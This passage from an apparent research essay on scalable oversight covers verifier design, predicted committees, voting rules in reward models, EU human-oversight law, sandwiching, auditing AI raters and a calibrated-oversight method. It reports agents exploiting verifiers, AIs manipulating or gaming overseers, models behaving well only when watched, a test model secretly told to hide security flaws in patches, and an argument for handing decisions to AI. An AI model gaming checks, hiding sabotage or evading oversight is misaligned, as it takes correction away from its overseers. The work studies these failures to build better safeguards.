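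To build a good verifier, designers have to think of ways to cheat it. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives examples from a set of long programming tasks. In one, the agent writes software that works out the layout of web pages. One setting has the same correct value for most elements on a page, so a program that always printed that value would have got most of them right. The designers therefore gave credit for an element only if all its values were correct. In another task, the agent writes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. An interpreter that ignored every error could have run all the test programs to the end, so the designers added some that were supposed to stop with an error. They also blocked the agent's code from reading the expected outputs or changing the file that held the reward, and attacked their own verifiers before release. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026)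 recommends routinely attacking a verifier with many odd inputs before training starts.

People also choose what is worth checking. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has a set of 68 open Erdős problems with formal statements. The mathematician Thomas Bloom picked them because he thought they were hard and interesting, which no proof checker can assess. On a public leaderboard for Lean, people can submit new problems, which go through careful review before they join the set, and a program verifies the solutions.

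The developers of the verifier in *Gaia2* noticed the strange messages full of code and added a style check, which stopped the exploit. Helff and colleagues' renaming test is a similar repair. In both cases somebody had to look at high-scoring answers and see that they were not what anyone wanted, because training would have looked successful from the reward alone.

AI systems can take on part of this work. One automated procedure in Gupta and Joshi's survey repaired nine of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. But in the same line of work, 61.9% of the replacement tests that language models wrote rejected the correct solution. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for mismatches between problems and their Lean versions, it found 91% of them, but only 24% of its warnings were right, so a person still had to go through them.

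A program could catch some faults in the research summary, but someone would still have to read it and decide whether it is fair. The program could check that every quotation matches its source, that every figure appears on the cited page, and that the summary mentions every trial in a public register. This would catch invented statistics and the omitted trial, two faults that human readers often miss. A trainee could still pass by naming all the trials in one sentence and then discussing only those that favour the drug. If a developer added a rule about how much space each trial gets, the trainee might fill that space with praise for the favourable trials.

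## If an AI can predict what people would say, are the people still needed?

An AI system might predict whether a panel of doctors and patients would judge a research summary to be fair, even though no program can decide that question itself. The reward model in ordinary RLHF already makes this kind of prediction on a small scale, but developers treat it as an imperfect copy of people's judgement. If its predictions became extremely accurate, developers would need another reason to keep asking people.

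### The committee that never meets

Sophie Bridgers and other Google DeepMind researchers behind the fact-checking experiment argued about this with a critic who had read their post on combining human and AI judgement. They had written that on questions about human values, people are by definition more accurate than any AI system. When the critic objected, they explained that they didn't mean that people are good at stating their values or at working out what those values imply. People in a hurry often get this wrong. Their claim was about what makes an answer about values correct:

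1. Something is a human value only if people actually hold it.
2. An AI system's action fits human values only if people would find it desirable under good conditions for judging it.
3. So people must have some part in confirming that an AI system is aligned with their values.

The critic agreed that people are the source of information about human values. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises, because the second is about what people *would* find desirable, and it is often possible to know that without asking them. For example, a woman's taste determines which birthday cake she would like best, but her husband may be able to choose it while she is at work.

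The critic's own argument uses this gap. With its unstated third premise written out, it runs:

1. A committee that reviews an AI's proposals is a physical system, so its verdict depends on the state of its members, the time and the proposal.
2. An AI that is good enough at predicting physical systems can work out the verdict before it acts.
3. The verdict is all that the AI needs from the committee.
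4. So if the prediction is accurate, the committee does not have to meet.

The critic added that a real committee is easier to manipulate because it exists in the physical world, where an AI can act on it.

A physical process can still be hard to predict, as the weather is. A committee's verdict on a contested proposal may depend on a chance remark by one member, and contested proposals are the ones people want a committee for. The third premise is even weaker, because real committees ask questions and send proposals back with reasons, and their members leave with changed opinions that affect the next verdict. An AI could try to predict all of that too, but it would be predicting a series of meetings that never took place, each of which depends on the ones before. If it predicts each meeting correctly 99% of the time and one mistake throws off every later prediction, it has a 90% chance of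 still being right after ten meetings and a 37% chance after 100.

Bridgers and colleagues replied to the "if" in the critic's conclusion:

1. Developers should rely on a predicted verdict only if they have good evidence that the prediction is accurate.
2. Evidence about what people would say has to come, at some point, from what people do say.
3. People's values change, and an AI system may drift, or may behave differently once testing is over.
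4. So people have to go on giving some input, however good the predictor becomes.

This argument holds, but its conclusion is more modest than the one they started with. They accepted that once people had found the predictor accurate, people could give less input and would not have to rate individual answers. People would then mainly check the predictor, and most decisions would go ahead without them.

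The two sides also disagreed about what the AI should predict. Bridgers and colleagues wanted to improve human judgement through deliberation, incentives to think carefully, and help from AI. They imagined writing a constitution by having carefully chosen people debate a series of questions. An AI then drafts principles from their answers and shows how these would work out in different situations. The people criticise the draft, and the AI revises it or points out where a criticism contradicts something they said earlier.

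The critic thought that trying to make people more accurate was doomed, because people are inconsistent even in neutral settings, their conclusions depend on what they happen to have read, and snap judgements may be part of what they value about being human. Instead, the critic thought an AI should learn an account of human values that is robust to inconsistency and disagreement.

That proposal makes the critic's other argument harder to use. Developers can check predictions of a real committee's verdicts by convening the committee now and then and comparing. But if the target is an account of values that no actual meeting expresses, a mismatch might mean either that the predictor was wrong or that the committee's verdict didn't reflect those values. Nobody can measure the predictor's accuracy without a rule for telling these apart, and choosing that rule requires a judgement about values.

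### A simulated Hugh

Christiano's 2014 thought experiment about Hugh and Arthur is an older form of the idea. Hugh rarely has time to consider an action at length, so Arthur predicts what Hugh would approve of if he did, and acts on that prediction.

Christiano was wary of making the reflection too long. A person who thought about a question for thousands of years might stop caring about the real world or become convinced he was living in a simulation. Christiano preferred to predict what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. Developers could then move to stronger and stranger overseers in small steps, each approved by the previous overseer.

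He also showed that an accurate prediction can mislead if it answers the wrong question. Suppose Arthur must either drive across a bridge or take a detour. Arthur puts the chance that the bridge will collapse at 1% and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, then

expected rating of crossing = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

expected rating of the detour = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

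Arthur drives across, although saving a few minutes isn't worth a 1% risk of death. If Hugh instead gives the detour 0.995 when the bridge is sound, because the delay hardly matters, the detour's expected rating rises to just over 0.995 and Arthur takes it. So the system has to predict both which option a committee would choose and how much its members would mind if the choice turned out badly.

A commenter on Christiano's proposal raised a more serious problem. In the thought experiment, a computer with unlimited power holds an atom-by-atom scan of Hugh. For every course of action open to Arthur, a fresh copy of Hugh reads a description of it and turns a dial to show how much he approves. Arthur then takes the action with the highest reading. The commenter pointed out that this search will find a sequence of actions whose description brainwashes Hugh into turning the dial all the way up.

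The prediction in this example is perfect, because the simulated man responds exactly as Hugh would. The trouble comes from searching so many options for the one that gets the strongest response.

Christiano replied that Hugh should ideally be smarter than whatever generates the actions, which amplification is supposed to ensure. He conceded that even a stupid generator will produce actions that Hugh misjudges if the search goes on long enough. He also noted that the harm would occur when the simulated Hugh read the description, not when Arthur carried out the actions. This only partly addresses the problem, since Arthur would still be acting on a plan chosen for its effect on the dial.

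The critic is partly right that a predicted committee is harder to manipulate. An AI can influence a real committee by flattering or threatening its members, or by controlling what they read before the meeting. None of this works on a prediction of how the members would vote if left alone. But an AI can also win approval by wording a proposal misleadingly, and an accurate prediction will show approval for any misleading proposal the members would approve. A real committee might hear 20 proposals a year, while an AI could try a million on the predicted one. As with picking the best of 1,000 answers, a search that large is likely to find a misleading proposal even if such proposals are very rare.

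Holding real meetings doesn't fully restore the protection. An AI that can predict the committee's responses can privately test proposals against those predictions and bring only the most persuasive one to the meeting. The real committee can still look for evidence that is not in the proposal, and change its procedures after it discovers that an earlier proposal misled it.

### Accuracy, endorsement and entitlement

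The case for keeping people involved rests on three separate claims, and better prediction affects each of them differently.

One argument for keeping people is that they judge more accurately than machines. This is an empirical claim, and it is false wherever an AI is more accurate, as Jain and colleagues' AI rater was on their full set of sentences. An AI could also be more accurate about what people want. A patient about to begin a long treatment may misjudge which side effects she will find bearable, and a system that has followed thousands of similar patients may predict this better than she can. Bridgers and colleagues accepted that people can be mistaken about what their own values imply.

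A different claim is that people's endorsement is part of what makes a standard right. On this view, a rule that summaries must mention weak trials is a good rule partly because the doctors and patients who depend on it accept it. Predicting their acceptance can't refute this view, since there would be little point in the prediction if their acceptance didn't matter. Whether prediction can replace asking people depends on which kind of acceptance counts. If it is what people would accept after reflection, an accurate prediction can replace asking them. If people must actually have considered the rule and accepted it, a prediction isn't enough, because it doesn't produce their acceptance. Bridgers and colleagues' premises combine the two kinds, requiring that people *actually* hold a value but only that they *would* find an action desirable.

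The remaining claim is that people are entitled to decide. Suppose a pollster has called every election correctly for 50 years. Few people would cancel the next election and install the candidate the pollster names, even if they were sure the forecast was right. Voters have a right to choose, which includes changing their minds on the day and choosing badly. Likewise, a patient has the right to refuse an operation even if her surgeon correctly predicts that she would later be glad to have had it. Even perfect prediction wouldn't refute this claim. That would take a moral argument, for example that good outcomes matter more than who decides, or that other people have a stronger right to decide.

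Entitlement requires less day-to-day work from people than it may seem to. Voters hand most decisions to representatives, and a hospital board can set a policy on research summaries without reading any. They must keep the power to take the decisions back and enough understanding to know when they should. Endorsement likewise concerns the standard far more than the score of each answer. The case for having people score 100,000 summaries therefore depends mostly on the claim about accuracy, which is the one that better prediction can defeat.

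### Whose verdict should the AI predict?

If an AI predicts what a committee would say, the committee still needs members, and they may disagree. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, shows that even perfect knowledge of everyone's opinion may not settle what the group should decide. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options. Suppose the options are rules for how a research summary should treat weak trials: leave them out (A), mention them with a warning (B), or give them the same space as other trials (C).

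| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three well-known voting rules pick three different winners:

- The Borda count gives an option 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. C gets 25 points, B gets 24 and A gets 20, so C wins.
- Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is C with six. Four of those six people prefer A to B, so A beats B by 12 votes to 11.
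- Ranked pairs looks at the options two at a time. Here the majorities go in a circle: 12 of the 23 people prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A. The rule drops the narrowest of these results, A's win over B, and B wins.

Even if an AI predicted all 23 rankings correctly, somebody would still have to choose a voting method before the rankings could determine which rule to put in the instructions for the summaries.

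Developers who train an ordinary reward model have already chosen a rule for combining people's preferences, often without noticing. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a reward model based on the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score here is its win rate, meaning how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. When the model fits the data as well as it can, its predicted win rate for each answer matches the actual one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. This is exact only if the model has unlimited comparisons and can assign any score to each answer, so real reward models follow the rule approximately.

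In the example, C wins 25 of its 46 comparisons, B wins 24 and A wins 20. The reward model would therefore favour equal space for weak trials, even though 13 of the 23 people prefer a warning. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule tends to reward broadly acceptable answers over ones that some people love and others hate, which critics regard as a bias towards blandness. Many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice and treat the minority's votes as noise. This leads to the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals an option beats by majority. Here each option beats one rival, so all three tie.

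The Borda rule is also sensitive to near-copies. Suppose someone adds a reworded version of C to the list, and people split evenly between the two versions. B now wins 37 of its 69 comparisons and C wins the equivalent of 36.5, so B overtakes C even though nobody has changed their mind. A language model can easily produce dozens of paraphrases of one answer, so the order of the rewards may depend partly on how many paraphrases are in the sample.

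Conitzer and colleagues propose making the choice of method explicit, and one version of their proposal is very close to the predicted committee. A model learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate any response. When a user asks a question, the system drafts many responses. It then simulates the ratings of a large, representative set of people, who never see the question, applies a chosen voting rule and returns the winner.

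The simulation's designers must decide who counts as affected, which characteristics make the sample representative, and who will speak for small children or animals. They must also decide whether to predict people's opinions as they are or after correcting for known quirks of human judgement. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" values behind such a correction correspond to anything real. They also worry that someone could misuse the correction to remove inconvenient feedback, and the same worry applies to Christiano's approval after reflection.

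Another approach is to involve the public earlier, when developers write the principles that AI raters apply. Conitzer and colleagues consider Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project, more principled than having researchers choose the list. This approach gives more people a say, but it doesn't avoid the voting problem, because the organisers still need a method for combining people's suggestions. Halpern and colleagues point out that someone must also use discretion when the principles conflict. Developers could also build different systems for different groups, but Conitzer and colleagues warn that this may divide people unnecessarily and that systems with different goals may come into conflict.

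### Handing over the decisions

Some researchers expect people to hand over far more than scoring to AI. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers a future in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing outside threats and making strategic decisions. The main reason is that even AI systems no cleverer than the best human experts might work more than 30 times as fast, so a developer that waited for people to check everything would fall behind. The post calls deferring in a rush hugely risky and says that more time for safety work would be much better.

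Redwood Research wants people to keep control of the long-run decisions that depend most on values, such as how Earth should be governed. The systems should also remain corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from a group of people or an institution that people run. The handover can be gradual. If the systems are trustworthy at everything except strategy, people can keep making the strategic choices until later systems are ready. The post's author hopes the first systems will be good enough to make the next ones wiser and better aligned, but acknowledges that this process may be hard to start. Given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over rivals, the author's personal estimate of the chance of managing the risks is above 90%.

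This division of labour keeps people's right to decide but gives up the claim that they judge best. However, strategic decisions also depend heavily on values. If a rival is catching up, for example, an AI system might have to decide whether to build a more capable successor before anyone is confident that the successor is aligned. That decision requires weighing the risk of an accident against the risk of losing the race, and people could reasonably disagree about how to do that. If AI systems make hundreds of such choices, they may settle much of the long-run future before consulting the people who are supposed to decide it.

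Bentham's Bulldog (2026), the pen name of a writer who was then a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, goes much further. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones, because they could be more virtuous than people, more intelligent and much faster. It adds that human societies have made terrible moral mistakes, and that it would be surprising if the present one were the first exception. Before any handover, the systems would have to show that they are not scheming, that they are good at philosophy and change their minds for good reasons, and that they have handled lower-stakes decisions well.

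Bentham's Bulldog treats predicting what people would say as a fallback. In the essay's view, if there are moral facts, the AI should follow them whether or not people agree, so people's endorsement no longer helps to make a standard right. If there are no such facts, the AI should decide as a parliament would, with seats allotted by predicting what people would believe after ideal reflection. For example, if 50% would hold one theory about the value of future lives, 30% another and 20% a third, the theories would get seats in those proportions.

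The essay also argues that people already have a reason to do whatever they would want to do after reflection. Someone about to drink poison has a reason to stop, even if they don't know it's poison. But the drinker wants to stay alive both before and after learning about the poison. The example therefore shows that better information can change what a person should do, but not that people should defer to a version of themselves whose basic aims have changed, the possibility that worried Christiano.

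Bentham's Bulldog offers three replies to the objection that a handover would disenfranchise people. First, most future minds may be digital, so keeping humans in charge could exclude far more beings than it protects. Second, people could keep the solar system and leave decisions about the rest of the universe to AI. Third, people disagree about whether having a say matters in itself or only because it leads to better decisions, and societies already let representatives decide and don't let children vote.

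The last reply is a real challenge to the claim of entitlement, but the comparison with representatives is weak. Voters can remove a representative who disappoints them, but the essay doesn't explain how people could reverse a handover once AI systems controlled the legal system. The point about digital minds depends on whether such minds would be conscious, which nobody knows.

Even this plan needs people at the start. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the systems are better at philosophy than the best humans, so people still have to certify the systems that will replace their judgement. Bridgers and colleagues made the same point about predicted committees. They disagree more sharply about what should happen when people reject an AI's moral conclusions after careful thought. Bridgers and colleagues were hesitant to assume that the AI knows best, while Bentham's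 Bulldog thinks people might well reject correct answers and takes that as a reason not to leave people in charge.

### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that "natural persons", meaning humans, can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include some used in hiring, education and border control. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

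The duties in Article 14 concern oversight of AI systems "during the period in which they are in use". The article doesn't regulate who or what scores a system's answers during training, so a company could train a hiring system entirely on an AI rater's scores and still comply, as long as people could properly oversee the finished system.

The duties do not yet apply because a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendments came into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

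Critics doubt that such rules work. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. He found that most of the evidence contradicts their shared assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. When American judges overruled defendants' algorithmic risk scores, they often did so to jail people the algorithm had recommended for release. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Reminding people about automation bias may not help much, because it persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

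Green also objects that these rules can make things worse. Having a human reviewer reassures the public that a flawed algorithm is safe to use. When the algorithm causes harm, the reviewer takes the blame instead of the officials who chose it. In a 2016 case he cites, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing if they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. But if a score may only support decisions that judges would have reached anyway, there is no reason to use it.

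Green proposes requiring a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that any human oversight it relies on is effective. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This shifts some responsibility from the person who checks each decision to people who can reject the system altogether. Most of Green's evidence comes from older tools such as risk scores, so the error rates may not apply to current AI systems, but his point about blame doesn't depend on those rates.

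Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, not by whether a person was present. They recommend several layers of oversight. If an AI system looks for bleeding in brain scans, for example, a radiologist can correct an individual report, a developer can watch for a decline in accuracy over many scans, and a compliance officer can order retraining. They warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do it. Regulators will also have to decide how to test oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works.

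There is little evidence about what oversight work is like over months. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months while they oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week and commented on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors found the work repetitive and disliked not knowing whether their comments made any difference. The researchers then redesigned the software. Tutors liked choosing which conversations to review and sharing examples with one another, but they remained unsure whether their work mattered. They had some reason for doubt, because the assistant's developers used their feedback to update it only once. With only eight participants, the study can't show how common these reactions are.

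## How can anyone check that a non-human overseer is reliable?

The natural way to check an AI rater is to compare its verdicts with verdicts that people already trust. This is easy for school mathematics, where the developer has an answer key and hardly needs the rater. The rater is most useful where people have no trusted verdict to compare with its own, as when a research summary draws on several fields and no specialist, or group of specialists, can tell whether it is right.

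*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that checking the overseer is difficult by definition, since the tasks that call for scalable oversight are the ones people struggle to evaluate. It also notes that if a system trained under such oversight appears to be misbehaving, people have to decide whether to trust the overseer or their own observations.

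### Sandwiching

Developers can test an overseer on easier tasks and hope that the result carries over to harder ones. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to do this called sandwiching, which uses tasks that specialists can judge but the overseer cannot judge unaided. In the original version, the overseers are ordinary people working with a language model whose ability falls between theirs and the specialists'. They try to get reliable work out of the model without help from specialists or anything specialists have written. The specialists then judge how well they did.

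In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a model give only sound medical advice, perhaps by accepting only answers that it gives consistently and supports with reasonable evidence. Doctors then check the advice. An AI rater can replace the untrained people. For example, a developer might use a debate to help a small model score 100 research summaries, because the model can't judge trial reports alone. Pharmacologists would then spend two days on each summary, and the developer would see how much closer the debate had brought the small model to their verdicts.

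Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first demonstration in 2022, using two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU is mostly practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question. They could chat freely with an AI assistant that made frequent mistakes.

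People with the assistant were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points more accurate than they had been unaided. Together they therefore outperformed both the people and the assistant working alone, which most of the teams in Vaccaro and colleagues' reviews did not do.

The study was small. Five people worked on each set of 100 questions, and the results exclude one of them, leaving four per task. Without help, the excluded people had scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, compared with 57% and 49% for the others, and had also beaten the model. Excluding them fits the sandwiching design, which requires a model stronger than the participants.

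Bowman and colleagues also simplified Cotra's proposal. They used an answer key instead of specialists, and they let participants talk to the model but not train it. The second change matters more here because no model was being trained to satisfy the participants. An overseer can agree with specialists on 100 fixed answers and still have a weakness that a model trained on its scores would learn to exploit. A full test would train one model on the overseer's scores and another on the specialists' scores, then have the specialists compare the two models.

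Later work has varied the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-specialists cannot say exactly what they want from a model or reliably check its output, for example because they know too little about software. An expert who took no part in the work judges how well the final document matches what the non-specialists had in mind. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people who made judgments with help from an AI system they knew was usually but not always right. It concludes that it is hard to give such people any further useful help. A new oversight method should therefore have to work better than simply showing people the AI's answer, as well as better than giving them no help.

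### Why success may not carry over

A method that works on sandwiched tasks may fail on tasks beyond every specialist. For example, debate might work on trial reports because a debater can quote the page that settles the question, but a harder question may have no such page. Specialists also count only the mistakes they can see. And a capable trainee might behave well only where someone can check, as some models with weak overseers have done.

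Researchers can also mislead themselves by trying many methods. If 20 useless methods each have a 5% chance of looking good to the specialists by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Bowman and colleagues want methods that would work on the first attempt without correction from specialists, because no such correction will be available when the methods are put to real use. To test for that, researchers would have to set aside some tasks and use them only once.

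I would trust a series of tests more than any single success. Researchers could keep the task fixed and use progressively weaker overseers, widening the gap between overseer and specialist. Developers would still have to extrapolate from the results to work beyond the specialists' level. If agreement with the specialists falls slowly as the gap widens, that is some reason to expect the method to keep working slightly beyond that level, while a collapse in agreement at some point would be a warning that it may not.

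### Correcting an AI rater with a small audit

If people can judge the outputs but can't afford to judge them all, they can audit a random sample. Say an AI rater passes 90% of 10,000 research summaries. The developer draws another 200 from the same source and has both the rater and people judge them. The rater passes 182 of these (91%) and the people pass 168 (84%), so the rater is too generous by 7 points:

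corrected pass rate = 90% − (91% − 84%) = 83%

This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the estimate is right on average whatever the size of the audit, and gives its variance:

variance = p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m

Here p is the rater's pass rate on the n outputs without a human verdict, d is the share of the m audited outputs on which the rater and the people disagree, and b is the rater's pass rate on the audited outputs minus the people's. If the rater wrongly passed 18 of 200 audited outputs and wrongly failed 4, then d = 0.11, b = 0.07 and the standard error is 2.3 points. The corrected rate is 83%, give or take 4.5 points. The 200 human verdicts alone would have given 84%, give or take 5 points, so adding the 10,000 machine verdicts improved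 the estimate only about as much as 50 more human verdicts would have.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding that when there are very few human labels, using them to correct an LLM judge's scores sometimes does worse than using the labels alone. The paper sets a minimum of 15 labels. But its simulations show that standard tests on uncorrected scores find differences between systems where none exist.

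*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents a way to correct for the bias of AI judges instead of building a better judge. That is sensible for measuring a system but doesn't help to train one, because training depends on the differences between scores, and taking, say, 7 points off every score leaves those differences unchanged.

### Why an audit goes stale

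Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an older correction from 1978. They estimate how often the rater passes good outputs and how often it passes bad ones. In the audit above, those rates are 164 out of 168 (97.6%) and 18 out of 32 (56.3%). Then

corrected pass rate = (rater's pass rate − rate for bad outputs) / (rate for good outputs − rate for bad outputs)

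= (0.900 − 0.563) / (0.976 − 0.563) ≈ 82%

The answer is nearly the same as before, but the two methods differ when the outputs change. Suppose that after some weeks of training, people would pass only 60% of the trainee's summaries, but the developer still relies on the old audit.

| What has changed | Rater passes | Estimate after subtracting 7 points | Lee and colleagues' estimate | True rate |
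|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are more bad summaries, of the same kinds as before | 81% | 74% | 60% | 60% |
| There are more bad summaries, and the rater now passes 95% of them | 97% | 90% | 97% | 60% |

Lee and colleagues' method still works after the first change, because it assumes only that the rater treats good and bad outputs as it did in the audit. Neither method works after the second change, which we should expect during training because training favours whatever the rater passes. Both estimates then rise while the summaries get worse.

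Even without any change, the rate for bad outputs has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way because it is based on only 32 summaries. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot audit of about ten good and ten bad outputs to find out which kind needs more human labels.

### When an audit finds no errors

An overseer may also get through an audit without a single mistake. If its true error rate is r, the chance that 300 random checks find nothing is (1 − r)^300. At r = 1% that is 0.99^300, or just under 5%, so after 300 clean checks a developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. (A quick rule is to divide 3 by the number of checks.)

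An error rate of 1% still means 100 errors in 10,000 outputs. The overseer from the earlier calculation, which is fooled by one output in 1,000, would get through 300 checks without a mistake 74% of the time. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 checks without a mistake, or 24 working years at two days per summary. The bound also applies only to outputs like those in the sample, so it becomes outdated just as the corrections do.

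Developers therefore need fresh audits throughout training. They should also check the highest-scoring outputs, where the overseer's errors that the trainee has learned to exploit will be concentrated. Those outputs aren't a random sample, so they can't go into the formulas, but an obviously bad one is a reason to stop the run.

A developer who adjusts the overseer after an audit needs new cases for the next audit. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to testing teams of people and AI agents. The agents answer questions about patients' records and state how confident they are. One question is whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The researchers use some cases to choose a rule for sending answers to a clinician, then test the rule, unchanged, on the rest.

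The test covered 16 systems and 750 cases. Two systems were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, the first needed clinicians to review 39.2% of its answers and the second only 29.6%, presumably because the second system's confidence better predicted its mistakes. Two equally accurate AI raters could differ in the same way. However, the test depends on later cases resembling earlier ones, and no agent in it was learning to get past the clinicians.

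### How good is the human yardstick?

Both corrections treat human verdicts as the truth. If the auditors and the AI rater both accept the same invented statistic, the audit records agreement and misses the error. Lee and colleagues also assume that people agree with one another or have some way to settle their differences.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption in mental health. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four AI models to messages invented to represent people in distress. They scored eight qualities, including empathy and potential harm, on five-point scales with written descriptions. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes together practising on other examples and discussing where they differed.

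The raters' agreement was poor. Only about 27% of the variation in the ratings reflected differences between the responses, and the rest came from the raters. For each of the eight qualities, the figure was between 9% and 30%. Agreement may have been low partly because the responses were similar in quality, which leaves little real variation to detect. The raters disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about those on attention disorders.

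Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the 27% to about 53%. By the standard formula, it would take nine psychiatrists to get above 75%, the usual mark for excellent agreement. But more raters help only if the differences between them are random, and these differences weren't. One of the eight qualities was how clearly a response stated the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 because they didn't remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy, and gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. In 96% of the cases where this psychiatrist gave a 4, the strict one gave a 2, which makes the average a 3, a score neither of them thought was right.

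An audit with a pass mark of 3 would have passed every reply if the developer had hired the lenient psychiatrist, but at most 8% with the strict one. No statistical correction can fix that. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such disagreements are, and judging a single written reply is unlike their normal work. Still, interviews suggested that each had a coherent view of good care. Auditors of a research summary could likewise agree that it leaves out a trial but disagree about how much that matters. It would help to record these two questions separately, since only the first tests the overseer's accuracy, while the second concerns the standard it is held to.

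### Calibrated Collective Oversight

Several flawed overseers might still be enough if their doubts carry the right weight. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, set that weight by watching how much harm occurs. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, restrains an agent while it works and doesn't produce scores for training. It goes as follows:

1. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility U, its own view of how good the action is. One of the options is always a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing.
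2. Each overseer scores every action. An action's penalty Δ is the total amount by which the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the baseline.
3. The system takes the action with the highest U − λΔ, where λ sets how cautious it is.
4. Someone records the loss ℓ, which in the simplest case is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't. The system then adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, where α is the target rate of harm and η is the size of the step.

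For example, suppose a coding agent rates a thorough patch at 0.9 and the baseline, a minimal patch, at 0.3, and the thorough patch has a penalty of 0.6. The thorough patch wins while 0.9 − 0.6λ is above 0.3, so it wins until λ reaches 1. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.3, each harmful patch raises λ by 0.285 and each safe one lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 safe patches to offset one harmful patch, which holds harm to about one patch in 20.

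Overman and Bayati prove that after T actions

average loss ≤ α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1) / T

Here λ₀ is the starting value of λ, and λ* is the value at which the baseline always wins. With λ₀ = 0, λ* = 1 and 300 actions, harm can exceed the target by at most 1.4 points. If the overseers barely distinguish harmful actions from the baseline, λ* is larger. At λ* = 10, the maximum excess rises to 11.4 points.

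The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, but it needs other assumptions:

- Someone observes the harm after each action. A limited delay, or random errors in recording harm, adds only a term that shrinks with time. If the record always misses some kinds of harm, the error doesn't shrink.
- The baseline never does any harm.
- The overseers' scores for every other action differ at least slightly from their scores for the baseline.

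Nothing on this list requires the overseers to be good at spotting harm. If they were useless at it, λ would rise until the agent fell back on the baseline often enough to meet the target. Meeting the target is therefore not evidence that the overseers are reliable.

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems, with different amounts of effort. In about half the cases, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten overseers, each a separate call to the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored every patch, and each overseer saw four random files from the project for context. The patch with the least effort was the baseline. The last column below, calculated from the first and last rows, shows how many problems a developer could expect to solve by ignoring the overseers and choosing at random between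 the thorough and minimal patches, in proportions that give the same share of flawed patches.

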